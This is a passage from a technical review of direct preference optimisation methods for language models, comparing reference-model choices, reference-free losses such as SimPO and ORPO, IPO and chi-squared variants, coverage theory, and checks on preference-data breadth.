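The last column combines three changes. Besides clipping the reference margin, these runs use a SimPO-trained reference and subtract a constant of 10 from the policy margin, so every pair needs a larger policy margin. Averaged over raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval results on the two Llama models, plain DPO scores 8.9 points below the full method and the clip alone scores 4.2 points below it, so the clip accounts for about half of the gain. The ablation has no run of plain DPO with both additions, so it doesn't show how much the clip contributes when the reference is better.

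A cleaner test used one SFT version of Llama-3-8B as both starting model and reference, with identical settings for both losses. Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO, and its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 60.4%, compared with 55.9% for DPO. This is decent evidence for the clip, but a smaller β also raises ranking accuracy. The test kept β fixed, so DPO might have closed part of the gap with better tuning.

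Hybrid-DPO may also make responses longer. On Mistral-7B Instruct, it beats DPO by 16.5 points on raw AlpacaEval (47.9 to 31.4) but by only 3.8 after length control. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so much of the raw gain probably comes from length. This would be expected from the loss. When a pair is pessimistic only because its chosen response is long, Hybrid-DPO keeps raising the long response's total log-probability relative to the short one's until it is higher.

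The clip itself adds no measurable training time (7.1 hours against 7.2 for DPO), but the full method needs a complete SimPO run first. The length-controlled score also rose from 50.4 to 55.7 with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 16.2 to 22.3 with a different preference dataset, HelpSteer2.

Pre-DPO, Pan and colleagues' method described above, improves the reference model without changing the loss. The model from a first run serves as the reference, or guide, for a second. If the first run, at β₁, reaches its optimum, the guide is the SFT model multiplied by exp(r/β₁), and a second run at β₂ multiplies this by exp(r/β₂). The result equals that of a single run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For the Qwen base model, the best values of β₁ and β₂ were 0.005 and 0.2, which combine to 0.0049, so in theory the second run has almost the same optimum as the first. The improvement must therefore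 come from the path training takes to the optimum, which fits Pan and colleagues' view that the guide works by reweighting pairs.

The method requires a second training run, and the guide has to suit the model. On Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, where SimPO does worse than DPO, a SimPO-trained guide gave a length-controlled score of 35.0, lower than ordinary DPO's. On Qwen2.5-7B Instruct it gave 54.6, slightly higher than with a DPO-trained guide.

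### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, keep the DPO loss but let the reference follow the policy. They call the method TR-DPO, for "trust region", and give two update rules:

- Soft update: after every training step, new reference weights = α · policy weights + (1 − α) · old reference weights.
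- Hard update: every τ steps, copy the policy's weights into the reference.

TR-DPO is meant to reduce overoptimisation, in particular the drift of probability to responses outside the data. One explanation, still a hypothesis, is that if the chosen responses lose probability early in training, the shrinking weights leave DPO too weak to reverse the decline. A hard update returns every pair's weight to ½. On a toy problem, averaged over 100 random seeds, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO moved it to the chosen ones. This result doesn't follow obviously from the loss function, because a pair whose weight has been reset to ½ still pushes only on the gap between its two responses.

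The soft update keeps the reference very close to the current policy. At α = 0.6, the reference consists of 60% of the current policy, 24% of the policy one step earlier, and so on. It lags the policy by less than one step on average, so the implicit rewards stay near zero and every pair keeps a weight close to ½. Pan and colleagues make the same point about frequent updates. The loss then resembles the unweighted version that could make Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerate, and only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves.

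Gorbatovski and colleagues first compared TR-DPO with DPO on dialogue and Reddit summaries, using three sizes of Pythia, with GPT-4 judging the outputs on 500 prompts. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of twelve comparisons. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model on summaries, TR-DPO with hard updates won 49.4% of the time and lost 41.0%, but with soft updates it won 40.0% and lost 47.8%. These results are weak evidence for TR-DPO, since most of the differences are small for 500 prompts.

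The gains look larger on general instructions. For Llama-3-8B after SFT, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. For the Instruct version, it rose from 40.3 to 43.5 and 42.8 respectively. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper, so differences between pipelines may account for part of the increase. Yuan and colleagues trained DPO and TR-DPO in one pipeline and found gains of 7.5 and 5.8 points on the same two models, but only 2.3 and 1.4 on the two Mistral models. TR-DPO seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the model.

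TR-DPO updates the reference model during training, which lets the trained model move further from the SFT model. With Pythia-2.8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and plotted GPT-4's ratings of the responses against KL divergence from the SFT model. DPO and TR-DPO scored alike at small distances. At larger distances, DPO's ratings fell sooner, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak. They conclude that lowering β in ordinary DPO can't achieve the same result. But in TR-DPO, β no longer limits the total distance from the SFT model, so a team has to measure that distance separately. The method also adds a setting, τ, the number of steps between reference updates, and its best value varies (it was 512 in the Pythia runs and 32 in the Llama runs). Because the reference changes during training, its log-probabilities can't be computed in advance.

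### When each round's model becomes the next reference

Iterative DPO, which Xu and colleagues ran on SafeRLHF, updates both the data and the reference each round, so it no longer penalises the distance the policy moved in earlier rounds. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its exact optimum, n rounds at β give the same policy as one run at β/n. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore produce the second optimum in the three-response table instead of the first. Small differences in reward also accumulate. If C's reward is 1.1 and B's is 1, C is 0.4 times as likely as B after one round at β = 0.5 and 18 times as likely after twenty.

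Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out where such loops end. They study a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and a table of the probabilities that judges prefer one to another. Two settings describe the loop. One is α, the extent to which the next reference follows the current policy; the rest comes from a fixed base reference. The other, written s here, is the share of compared responses that the current policy generates. The main proofs concern identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum is

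π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( win rate of y / β )

where the win rate is y's average chance of beating a sampled response. A parallel analysis of DPO gives the same qualitative results. Chen, He and colleagues use the inverse of β, so the conditions below are converted.

Loops can oscillate when preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Let each of three responses beat the next with probability ½ + d, and let the base reference be uniform. The balanced policy is then unstable if

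α² + d²s² / (3β²) > 1

Suppose each response beats the next 80% of the time (d = 0.3) and all data are on-policy (s = 1). The policy keeps circling when β is below 0.17 with a fixed reference, and when β is below 0.40 at α = 0.9. With a fully refreshed reference, it keeps circling at every β. These thresholds don't carry over directly to DPO because IPO's win rates lie between 0 and 1.

When judges agree on a consistent ranking, the danger is collapse. The proof requires preferences that do not weaken as responses lie further apart in the ranking, a condition that Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy. With α = 1, entropy (a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability) eventually falls in every round, until the top response has all the probability. With α below 1, the fixed base reference prevents total collapse, but the policy becomes arbitrarily concentrated as s/(β(1 − α)) grows.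 The update rule explains why. Once the policy stops changing, it equals

π_ref(y) · exp( win rate of y / (β(1 − α)) )

up to normalisation. A reference that follows the policy at α = 0.9 thus has the same long-run effect as a fixed reference with one tenth of the β.

There is also a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy for any preferences:

α + (s / 2β) · N < 1

Here N is the spectral norm of the preference table after subtracting ½ from every entry. It measures how far preferences are from even splits. In the rock-paper-scissors example N is 0.52, so a loop with a fixed reference is certain to settle if β exceeds 0.26. In practice this means keeping some of the original reference, mixing in responses from other sources, or raising β.

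Chen, He and colleagues simulated these equations without training a language model. They built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings of several responses per prompt, and ran 3,000 rounds on each. Oscillation grew with α and with s/β in the circular tables, and entropy fell towards zero in the consistent ones. Only 118 of the 5,042 tables were circular, and even those arose partly because the researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness. Collapse is therefore a more realistic worry than oscillation, though 3,000 rounds is far more than anyone runs.

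In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained an SFT version of Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds. They labelled its responses with a reward model and flipped some labels at random. The figures are win rates against the initial SFT model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Reference and share of flipped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy, none | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Latest policy, 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
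| Merged model, none | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Merged model, 10% | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO was still improving in the third round, so updating the reference did no visible harm over three rounds. It got worse when 10% of the labels were flipped. The drop of 1.8 points is small for 1,000 test prompts, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1.

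Fu and Xue's remedy, TPMM-DPO, makes the next reference a weighted average of the parameters of all models so far. It learns the weights from the preference pairs and adds a bonus for spreading them out, because otherwise they concentrate on a single model. An unweighted average also prevented the drop but reached only 63.7 in the third round with 10% of labels flipped. Averaging keeps older models in the reference, which is roughly what a lower α does in Chen, He and colleagues' equations. The advantage with clean labels suggests that averaging does more than cancel noise. But Fu and Xue report no run that keeps the SFT model as the reference for all three rounds, which would take less compute and might do as well.

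### Training without a reference

The simplest way to remove the reference is to delete it from the loss and use β log π(y) as the reward. Liu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. In effect, the reference becomes a uniform distribution over all possible strings. Suppose we add a thousand nonsense strings, each with a reward of 0, to A, B and C in the example. At β = 0.5, the optimum gives the nonsense strings 98% of the probability. Real training starts from an SFT model and stops long before that optimum, but nothing in the loss discourages it.

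Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral-7B SFT model with three losses, using the best β for each. One loss uses the probability of the prompt given the response as the reward, which amounts to DPO with a reference that ignores the prompt.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Output length in tokens | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
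| Raw probability | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Probability of the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

The raw-probability loss ranked the most pairs correctly, but its answers were worse than DPO's and twice as long. The two losses that divide by a reference probability kept lengths under 400 tokens, which suggests that this division restrains length. The raw-probability loss, which uses no reference, worked best at a β of 100. At that value, a pair's weight falls below 1% once the chosen response leads by 0.05 in log-probability, so training on a pair stops almost as soon as it is ranked correctly.

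Practical reference-free methods put something in the reference's place. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token and require a minimum lead. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r) − γ )

SimPO addresses the mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the probabilities that govern generation. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so training doesn't have to raise a long chosen response's total log-probability above that of a short rejected one. Without this normalisation, their models wrote longer and worse answers, as Liu and colleagues' models did. SimPO also uses a target margin γ, which keeps a pair's weight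 above ½ until the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by γ. As γ increases, quality first improves and then declines.

SimPO's β multiplies an average log-probability per token, so its values are much larger than DPO's. On a 300-token response, a β of 2.5 is equivalent to 0.008 per token, close to a small DPO coefficient. With γ = 1.2, the chosen response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected response's by 0.48, which makes its typical token about 1.6 times as likely.

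The SimPO loss has no term that measures distance from the starting model. Meng and colleagues nevertheless report a low KL divergence, which they attribute to a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the tendency of language models to retain prior knowledge. Training on narrow preference data removes the benefit of having many domains. Pan and colleagues describe SimPO as less robust than DPO and more prone to forgetting.

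Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, replace the anchor with a likelihood term. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation, merges SFT and preference training into one stage:

−(1/|y_c|) · log π(y_c) − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_c) / odds(y_r) ) )

Here odds(y) = p/(1 − p), and p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with SFT on chosen responses only, the rejected ones became more likely too. ORPO's odds-ratio term counteracts this, while its likelihood term helps keep the chosen responses' probability from falling. In their main runs, λ was between 0.1 and 0.25, which makes ORPO mostly SFT with a mild penalty on rejected responses. It pulls the model towards the responses in the dataset rather than towards the starting model, so it does little to prevent narrow outputs when those responses are all of one kind.

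ORPO removes a training stage as well as the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, had a raw win rate of 6.35% after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT followed by DPO. Two Mistral-7B models trained with ORPO scored 11.33% and 12.20%, against 10.99% for the DPO-trained Zephyr-Beta. The standard errors are about 1 percentage point, so the lead over Zephyr is not reliable.

### How much of the advantage is tuning?

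The published comparisons seem to conflict. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beats DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 6.4 points on Mistral-7B after SFT (21.5 to 15.1), 5.3 on Mistral-7B Instruct and 4.4 on Llama-3-8B Instruct. Liu and colleagues find that DPO outperforms the reference-free alternatives they consider when β is set appropriately.

Tuning explains most of the disagreement over ORPO, which scores 14.7 on the length-controlled version of the benchmark. Zephyr, trained using DPO with β = 0.1, scores 13.42, while Liu and colleagues' DPO model with β = 0.01 scores 16.25. DPO is therefore behind ORPO at the higher β and ahead at the lower one, but its lead of about 1.5 points is little more than one standard error. Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard instead of training ORPO themselves. Meng and colleagues list the same score, with a raw win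 rate of 12.2 that matches Hong and colleagues' better Mistral model, so both comparisons probably use the same ORPO weights.

Tuning explains much less of SimPO's advantage. Liu and colleagues did not test SimPO, and the loss they tested lacks the length normalisation that SimPO depends on. Their best DPO score is only about 1 point above Meng and colleagues' DPO result and 5 points below SimPO's, although differences in training make that comparison rough. Even nominally identical set-ups can give very different scores. Yuan and colleagues' DPO run from a Mistral SFT model scored 22.6, while Meng and colleagues' scored 15.1. That difference is larger than the whole advantage claimed for SimPO, so only comparisons within one pipeline are very informative.

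Pan and colleagues made the fairest of these comparisons. They searched seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, and tuned SimPO's settings and both learning rates. Starting from base models after SFT, SimPO still scored higher, by 13.1 to 10.5 on Llama-3.2-3B and 34.7 to 24.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the instruction-tuned versions, DPO scored higher, by 36.3 to 33.8 and 52.2 to 51.7 respectively. The best β for both base models was 0.005, the lowest value tried, so a smaller one might have narrowed the gap, though it might also have broken the model, as 0.005 did in Liu and colleagues' Tülu run.

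Pan and colleagues suggest that length explains the split. The base models trained on public UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses differ in length by 46.5% on average. The instruction-tuned models trained on pairs of their own responses, which differed by 29.6% for Llama and 22.4% for Qwen, so length normalisation had less to correct. Yuan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since SimPO beat DPO even from instruction-tuned models when those models trained on the public pairs. However, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO also beat DPO when instruction-tuned models trained on their own responses, which does not fit. A team with pairs of very unequal length has good reason to try SimPO. With evenly matched pairs, a search over β is a less demanding first step, and a fixed reference adds little computation once its log-probabilities are stored.

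## Checking whether the preference data are too narrow

Correcting or replacing the reference model changes how strongly DPO learns from each pair, but the loss still has no term for responses outside the pairs. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) describe DPO and its relatives as offline methods because they sample no new responses from the policy during training and use only those in the dataset. If the dataset's responses are few or all of one kind, many policies fit them equally well, and some of those are bad.

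### What a comparison fixes

In the three-response example, the reference gives A 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. Suppose the dataset holds a single pair, in which a judge preferred B to A, and β is 0.1. Two very different policies then have the same DPO loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly B | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.387 | 0.98 |
| Mostly C | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.9099 | 0.387 | 1.90 |

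The mostly-B and mostly-C policies both make B 900 times as likely as A, and the loss depends only on this ratio. If C is as good as B, the only problem with the mostly-C policy is that it is further from the reference than it needs to be. If C is gibberish with a reward of 0, the mostly-B policy scores 0.80 on the RLHF objective, the untrained reference 0.30, and the mostly-C policy −0.10.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extend this to any finite dataset. The log-ratios log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) of all possible responses form one long vector. Each comparison becomes a row with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, and the loss depends on the vector only through its products with these rows. There are far more possible responses than rows, so the vector can move in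 many directions without changing the loss. These directions form the null space of the matrix of rows. One of them lowers the log-ratio of every response in the data by the same amount. Because probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability goes to responses outside the data.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the loss has infinitely many minima of this kind under two conditions. Each prompt must have some response missing from the data, which is always true of text. The null space must also contain a non-zero vector confined to responses in the data. They consider this second condition harder to meet and illustrate it with contradictory judgements, where one label prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. But the equal shift described above meets it in every dataset. Contradictory judgements add a minimum at finite log-ratios, which unopposed judgements do not have.

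If we draw a prompt's responses as points and join each compared pair with a line, all the responses in a connected group can gain or lose probability by the same factor without changing the loss. Three comparisons that link four responses in a chain leave one group free to shift in this way, while three separate pairs leave three. However many comparisons there are, the loss doesn't limit the total probability of responses outside the data.

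To see whether training reaches the bad solutions, Rafailov and colleagues used a small recurrent network that makes three choices in a row, each from three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They ran SFT on three of these sequences and then trained on one preference between two of those three. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method with a hinge loss, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three methods tended to move a large share of the probability to a few sequences outside the data. The value of β made little difference, as expected from the algebra, because the loss is flat in these directions at any β. The DPO results varied widely across three repetitions with the same β, and in one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case by using a single preference. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find these solutions,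 but not how often it does so with tens of thousands of pairs.

### Counterexamples that depend on a zero

Xu and colleagues give a counterexample in which DPO can reach a policy that RLHF cannot. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of ½ each and y₃ zero, and the only preference in the data is for y₁ over y₂. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(y₂)/π(y₁))^β), which is lowest when π(y₂) is zero. A policy with 0.1 on y₁ and 0.9 on y₃ therefore minimises it. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor, which leaves y₃ at zero. The example completes the proof that the policies exact RLHF can reach with a reward model fitted to the data are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

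So DPO can find any solution that RLHF reaches by exploiting a faulty reward model. The claim that DPO can also find worse ones depends on the reference giving y₃ zero probability. If that probability is above zero, a DPO solution is also the RLHF optimum for a reward model that fits the data equally well, namely the solution's own implicit reward. For example, exact RLHF produces the mostly-C policy if the reward model correctly ranks B above A but scores C 0.34 higher than B. RLHF's advantage in that case is that its reward model is less likely to make this mistake, or that a developer can clip the reward model's scores.

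*The Importance of Online Data* gives a stricter version of Xu and colleagues' example. Their single preference judgement implies an unlimited reward gap, which real rewards don't have. In the stricter proof, the true rewards are bounded and DPO's implicit reward is almost exactly right on the reference model's own samples. Suppose the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.01, at β = 0.1. Each response then has e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, times its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to y₃. Because the reference model gives y₃ zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

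The general condition is global coverage, which holds with constant C if no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference model. DPO can fail without this condition, as in the example, whereas a bounded reward model is enough to bound the reverse KL under RLHF. When global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall from the best attainable objective is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on samples from the reference model. Both results assume that the preference pairs also come from the reference model.

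A language model's final layer, a softmax, gives every token a positive probability, so no response has a reference probability of exactly zero. If y₃ had a reference probability of one in ten billion and y₁ and y₂ were equally good, the reverse KL would be about 1.9 nats. At β = 0.1, this lowers the objective by 0.19, which is a small penalty. The main harm would be that 9.5% of the answers might be bad.

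The positive theorem doesn't help either. The constant C must cover a policy that always gives the same response, so it is at least one divided by the smallest reference probability of any response. An ordinary 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of e^(−100), which makes C larger than 10^43. No realistic error is small enough to make C√ε useful. The proofs therefore don't settle the practical question either way, and the answer depends on how the network generalises from the responses in the data to other responses.

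### How generalisation changes the outcome

Two simulations in *The Importance of Online Data* isolate the effect of generalisation. In the first, each of 100 responses has 16 numerical features, and both the reward and the policy depend on those features. The dataset has 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. DPO and reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely while the chosen responses in the data became less likely. In the second simulation, each of 500 responses has its own independent parameter, and the comparisons cover only half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen responses, but their rewards were random and the data held no information about which were good. A fall in the probability of chosen responses can therefore accompany success or failure, depending on whether what the model learns from the compared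 responses also applies to the unseen ones.

Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network on a task with 8 prompts and 8 possible responses, with one correct response per prompt and only a few comparisons for each. DPO raised the probability of one unseen wrong response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO with a KL penalty kept their probabilities low and learned the correct answers.

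The most useful evidence from a real language model comes from the SafeRLHF experiment, in which Xu and colleagues removed preference pairs in two steps. All three runs below start from the Llama-2-7B model that had further SFT on safe responses.

| Pairs used for DPO | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |

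Removing pairs of two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness, presumably because the chosen response in such a pair is itself unsafe. Pairs of two safe responses were the only ones in which helpfulness decided the preference. Once these were removed too, every remaining pair had one safe and one unsafe response, and the model became safer but lost more than 5 points of helpfulness. The smaller dataset may explain part of the loss, but one would expect this pattern from preference data that compare responses only on safety.

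### Unanimous labels and a fixed target

Preference data can also be narrow in their labels. Fisch and colleagues showed that when every label for a pair favours the same response, the implied reward gap is infinite, so training pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero at any β. In the single-pair example, lowering the loss from 0.387 to 0.1 at β = 0.1 requires reducing A's probability to less than one in a billion.

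*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats an argument from the 2023 paper that introduced IPO, that a separately trained reward model regularises RLHF because its reward gaps stay finite in practice. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this regularisation, which means the policy can end up always giving the same response.

IPO scores a response by its win rate instead of a reward, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) measures that rate against samples from the reference model. A win rate can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can therefore outweigh the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. For one pair, the IPO loss is

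( policy margin − reference margin − 1/(2β) )²

The policy margin should therefore exceed the reference margin by exactly 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Going past the target raises the loss again. When several judges compare the same pair and disagree, the loss is lowest at a smaller lead over the reference margin:

| Judges who prefer the response | Best lead under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best lead under IPO, β = 0.1 |
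|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

The same β is a much stronger constraint in IPO than in DPO, so the two columns are not a fair comparison at any one value of β. The important difference is at the bottom of the table. With five judges, chance often determines whether one dissents. That makes little difference under IPO, but under DPO the loss has a finite minimum only if one does. The drawback of IPO is that it barely distinguishes a response that wins 95% of the time from one that always wins. With one judgement per pair, it also sets the same target for a near tie as for an obvious win.

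IPO's bounded targets don't guarantee varied outputs, because a small β still amplifies majority preferences. Suppose a judge compares each pair of the three responses once and ranks them B, C, A. DPO pushes the probability of B towards 1 at every β. Minimising the IPO loss at β = 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.31, B 0.59 and C 0.10, but at β = 0.1 it gives B almost 0.99.

IPO doesn't correct the ranking of strongly pessimistic pairs either. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference margin is below −1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. For example, at β = 0.1, a reference margin of −30 leads to a policy margin of −25.

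IPO does not remove the need for coverage either. With the single pair "B over A" at β = 0.1, its loss is zero whenever B is about 74 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of the third output. The policies (0.012, 0.888, 0.10) and (0.0013, 0.0987, 0.90) both meet this condition. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that without global coverage, IPO can have infinite reverse KL even if it minimises its loss exactly with unlimited data. In the tree experiment, IPO moved probability to unseen sequences, as the other methods did.

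The experimental case for IPO is modest. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment by IPO's inventors in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid it. Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β, as its smaller targets would suggest. A more informative result is that the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO, although the smallest showed it almost immediately under every loss.

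### A stronger penalty on large ratios

A limit on the reverse KL doesn't prevent a policy from greatly overproducing a rare response. If the reference produces some response once in 5 billion samples and the policy produces it 10% of the time, that response adds only 2 nats to the reverse KL, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio itself. The same response would add tens of millions to that penalty.

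Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), is a small change to DPO. Write z for π(y)/π_ref(y). DPO's implicit reward is β log z, and χPO's is

β (z + log z)

χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each pair. When z is far below 1, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. When z is large, the linear term takes over, so a modest rise in probability is enough to account for a large reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. The optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. Under the combined penalty the limit is about 11, give or take a constant factor.

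This limit matters for responses that are missing from the data. If 1,000 comparisons for a prompt include no responses from some group, the group's total reference probability is probably around one in a thousand or less. The χPO optimum then gives the group roughly 1% at most, even if its implicit reward is completely wrong. A factor of 22,000 could give it most of the policy's probability.

Huang and colleagues show that χPO requires weaker coverage than DPO. A policy's coverage coefficient is the ratio of its probability to the reference's, averaged over the policy's own samples. A low coefficient means that the reference often produces what the policy produces. With n pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of any given policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(coefficient/n), where the coefficient is that policy's own. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the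 largest coefficient among all policies the network can represent. A policy that picks the best of ten reference samples has a coefficient of at most 10, so χPO needs only a moderate number of pairs to compete with it. χPO has no useful guarantee against a policy that always writes one particular long response, but such policies don't weaken its guarantee against others.

The theorem requires that the pairs come from the reference model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the implicit rewards stay within a known range for all responses, including unseen ones. The bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on a coefficient that nobody knows in advance. The χPO loss by itself depends only on the responses in each pair, so with the single pair "B over A" it leaves C undetermined, as DPO does.

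Huang and colleagues also construct a case where DPO fails although the reference gives every response a positive probability. A default response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.05 each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The remaining response has a probability of 0.40 and a reward of 0. The learner considers only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response has the reward of 1. In about 12% of datasets of ten comparisons, neither rare response appears, and the learner may choose the wrong reward function.

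At β = 0.1, the DPO policy then gives the worthless rare response 94% of the probability, and the average reward drops from the reference's 0.30 to 0.03. The χPO policy, fitted to the same mistaken reward, gives that response 26% and the default 72%, and its average reward is 0.36. In a related construction, Huang and colleagues prove that adding an SFT term to the DPO loss doesn't solve the problem. The example is contrived, since a real network isn't limited to two hypotheses, but it proves that the KL penalty can be weak even when no probabilities are zero.

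Their language-model experiment used Pythia-1B and the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

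With the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO helps by tolerating a bad choice of β or too much training. Part of that tolerance is automatic, because the added term strengthens the penalty at any given β. A team that tunes DPO carefully and stops early might gain little from χPO, at least on this evidence from one small model and one task. χPO is most useful where tuning is expensive or unreliable.

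### Checks before training

None of these studies tested a cut-off for how broad a preference dataset has to be. The following checks can find gaps in the data, but passing them doesn't prove the data are broad enough.

The first check is how many responses each prompt has and how the comparisons connect them. If each prompt has only one pair, anything else the model learns about responses to that prompt has to generalise from other prompts. When there is money for more labels, comparing a new response with one already in the data is better than adding an unconnected pair. The next check is to read about 200 pairs and note whether the two responses differ in correctness, length, tone, format or refusal. If nearly all the pairs differ in the same respect, the dataset resembles SafeRLHF after the second filter and needs pairs that compare the missing qualities.

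It also helps to count how many chosen and rejected responses each source model wrote. A dataset with ten source models is still narrow if one strong model wrote most of the chosen responses and weak ones wrote the rest, because DPO can then fit the labels by learning to recognise the strong model's style. One test is to leave out all pairs from one source, train briefly, and see whether the implicit reward still ranks those pairs correctly. Some pairs should come from the SFT model, because the theorems assume such pairs and the models in Xu and colleagues' iterative runs on SafeRLHF became much safer with them.

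Label agreement can be measured by having five judges relabel a few hundred pairs. If the judges split on a pair but the dataset records only one vote, DPO has no finite target for that pair, even though the preference is close. Collecting more votes, using IPO or giving the opposite label a small weight would help. With β = 0.1, a weight of 5% puts the DPO minimum at a lead of 29 nats, which is large but finite. If the judges agree on almost every pair, the rejected responses may be too poor for the data to show much about how to choose among good answers.

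The earlier check on log-probabilities tests whether the reference would produce the responses in the dataset. It is just as important to check whether the dataset covers the responses the model produces, because the loss leaves the policy's other responses unconstrained. This final check involves sampling several answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting model, then measuring what share of them resemble nothing in the pairs for the same or similar prompts. These answers correspond to C in the example. If they make up a substantial share, the next step is to collect comparisons that include them and repeat the measurement after a short pilot run, since training may have shifted the policy towards kinds of response that the starting model rarely wrote.

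## Setting the KL coefficient

Once a team has chosen a reference model and a dataset, the main hyperparameter left to set is the KL coefficient, β. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were both trained with β = 0.1, as Liu and colleagues note. At the theoretical optimum, a value that small turns mild preferences into near-certainties. Its effect on a real DPO run is harder to predict, because β is only a scale factor in the DPO loss and doesn't fix how far the policy moves from the reference.

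### The ratio of two responses at the optimum

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by Z. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z, and taking logarithms leaves

log( π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

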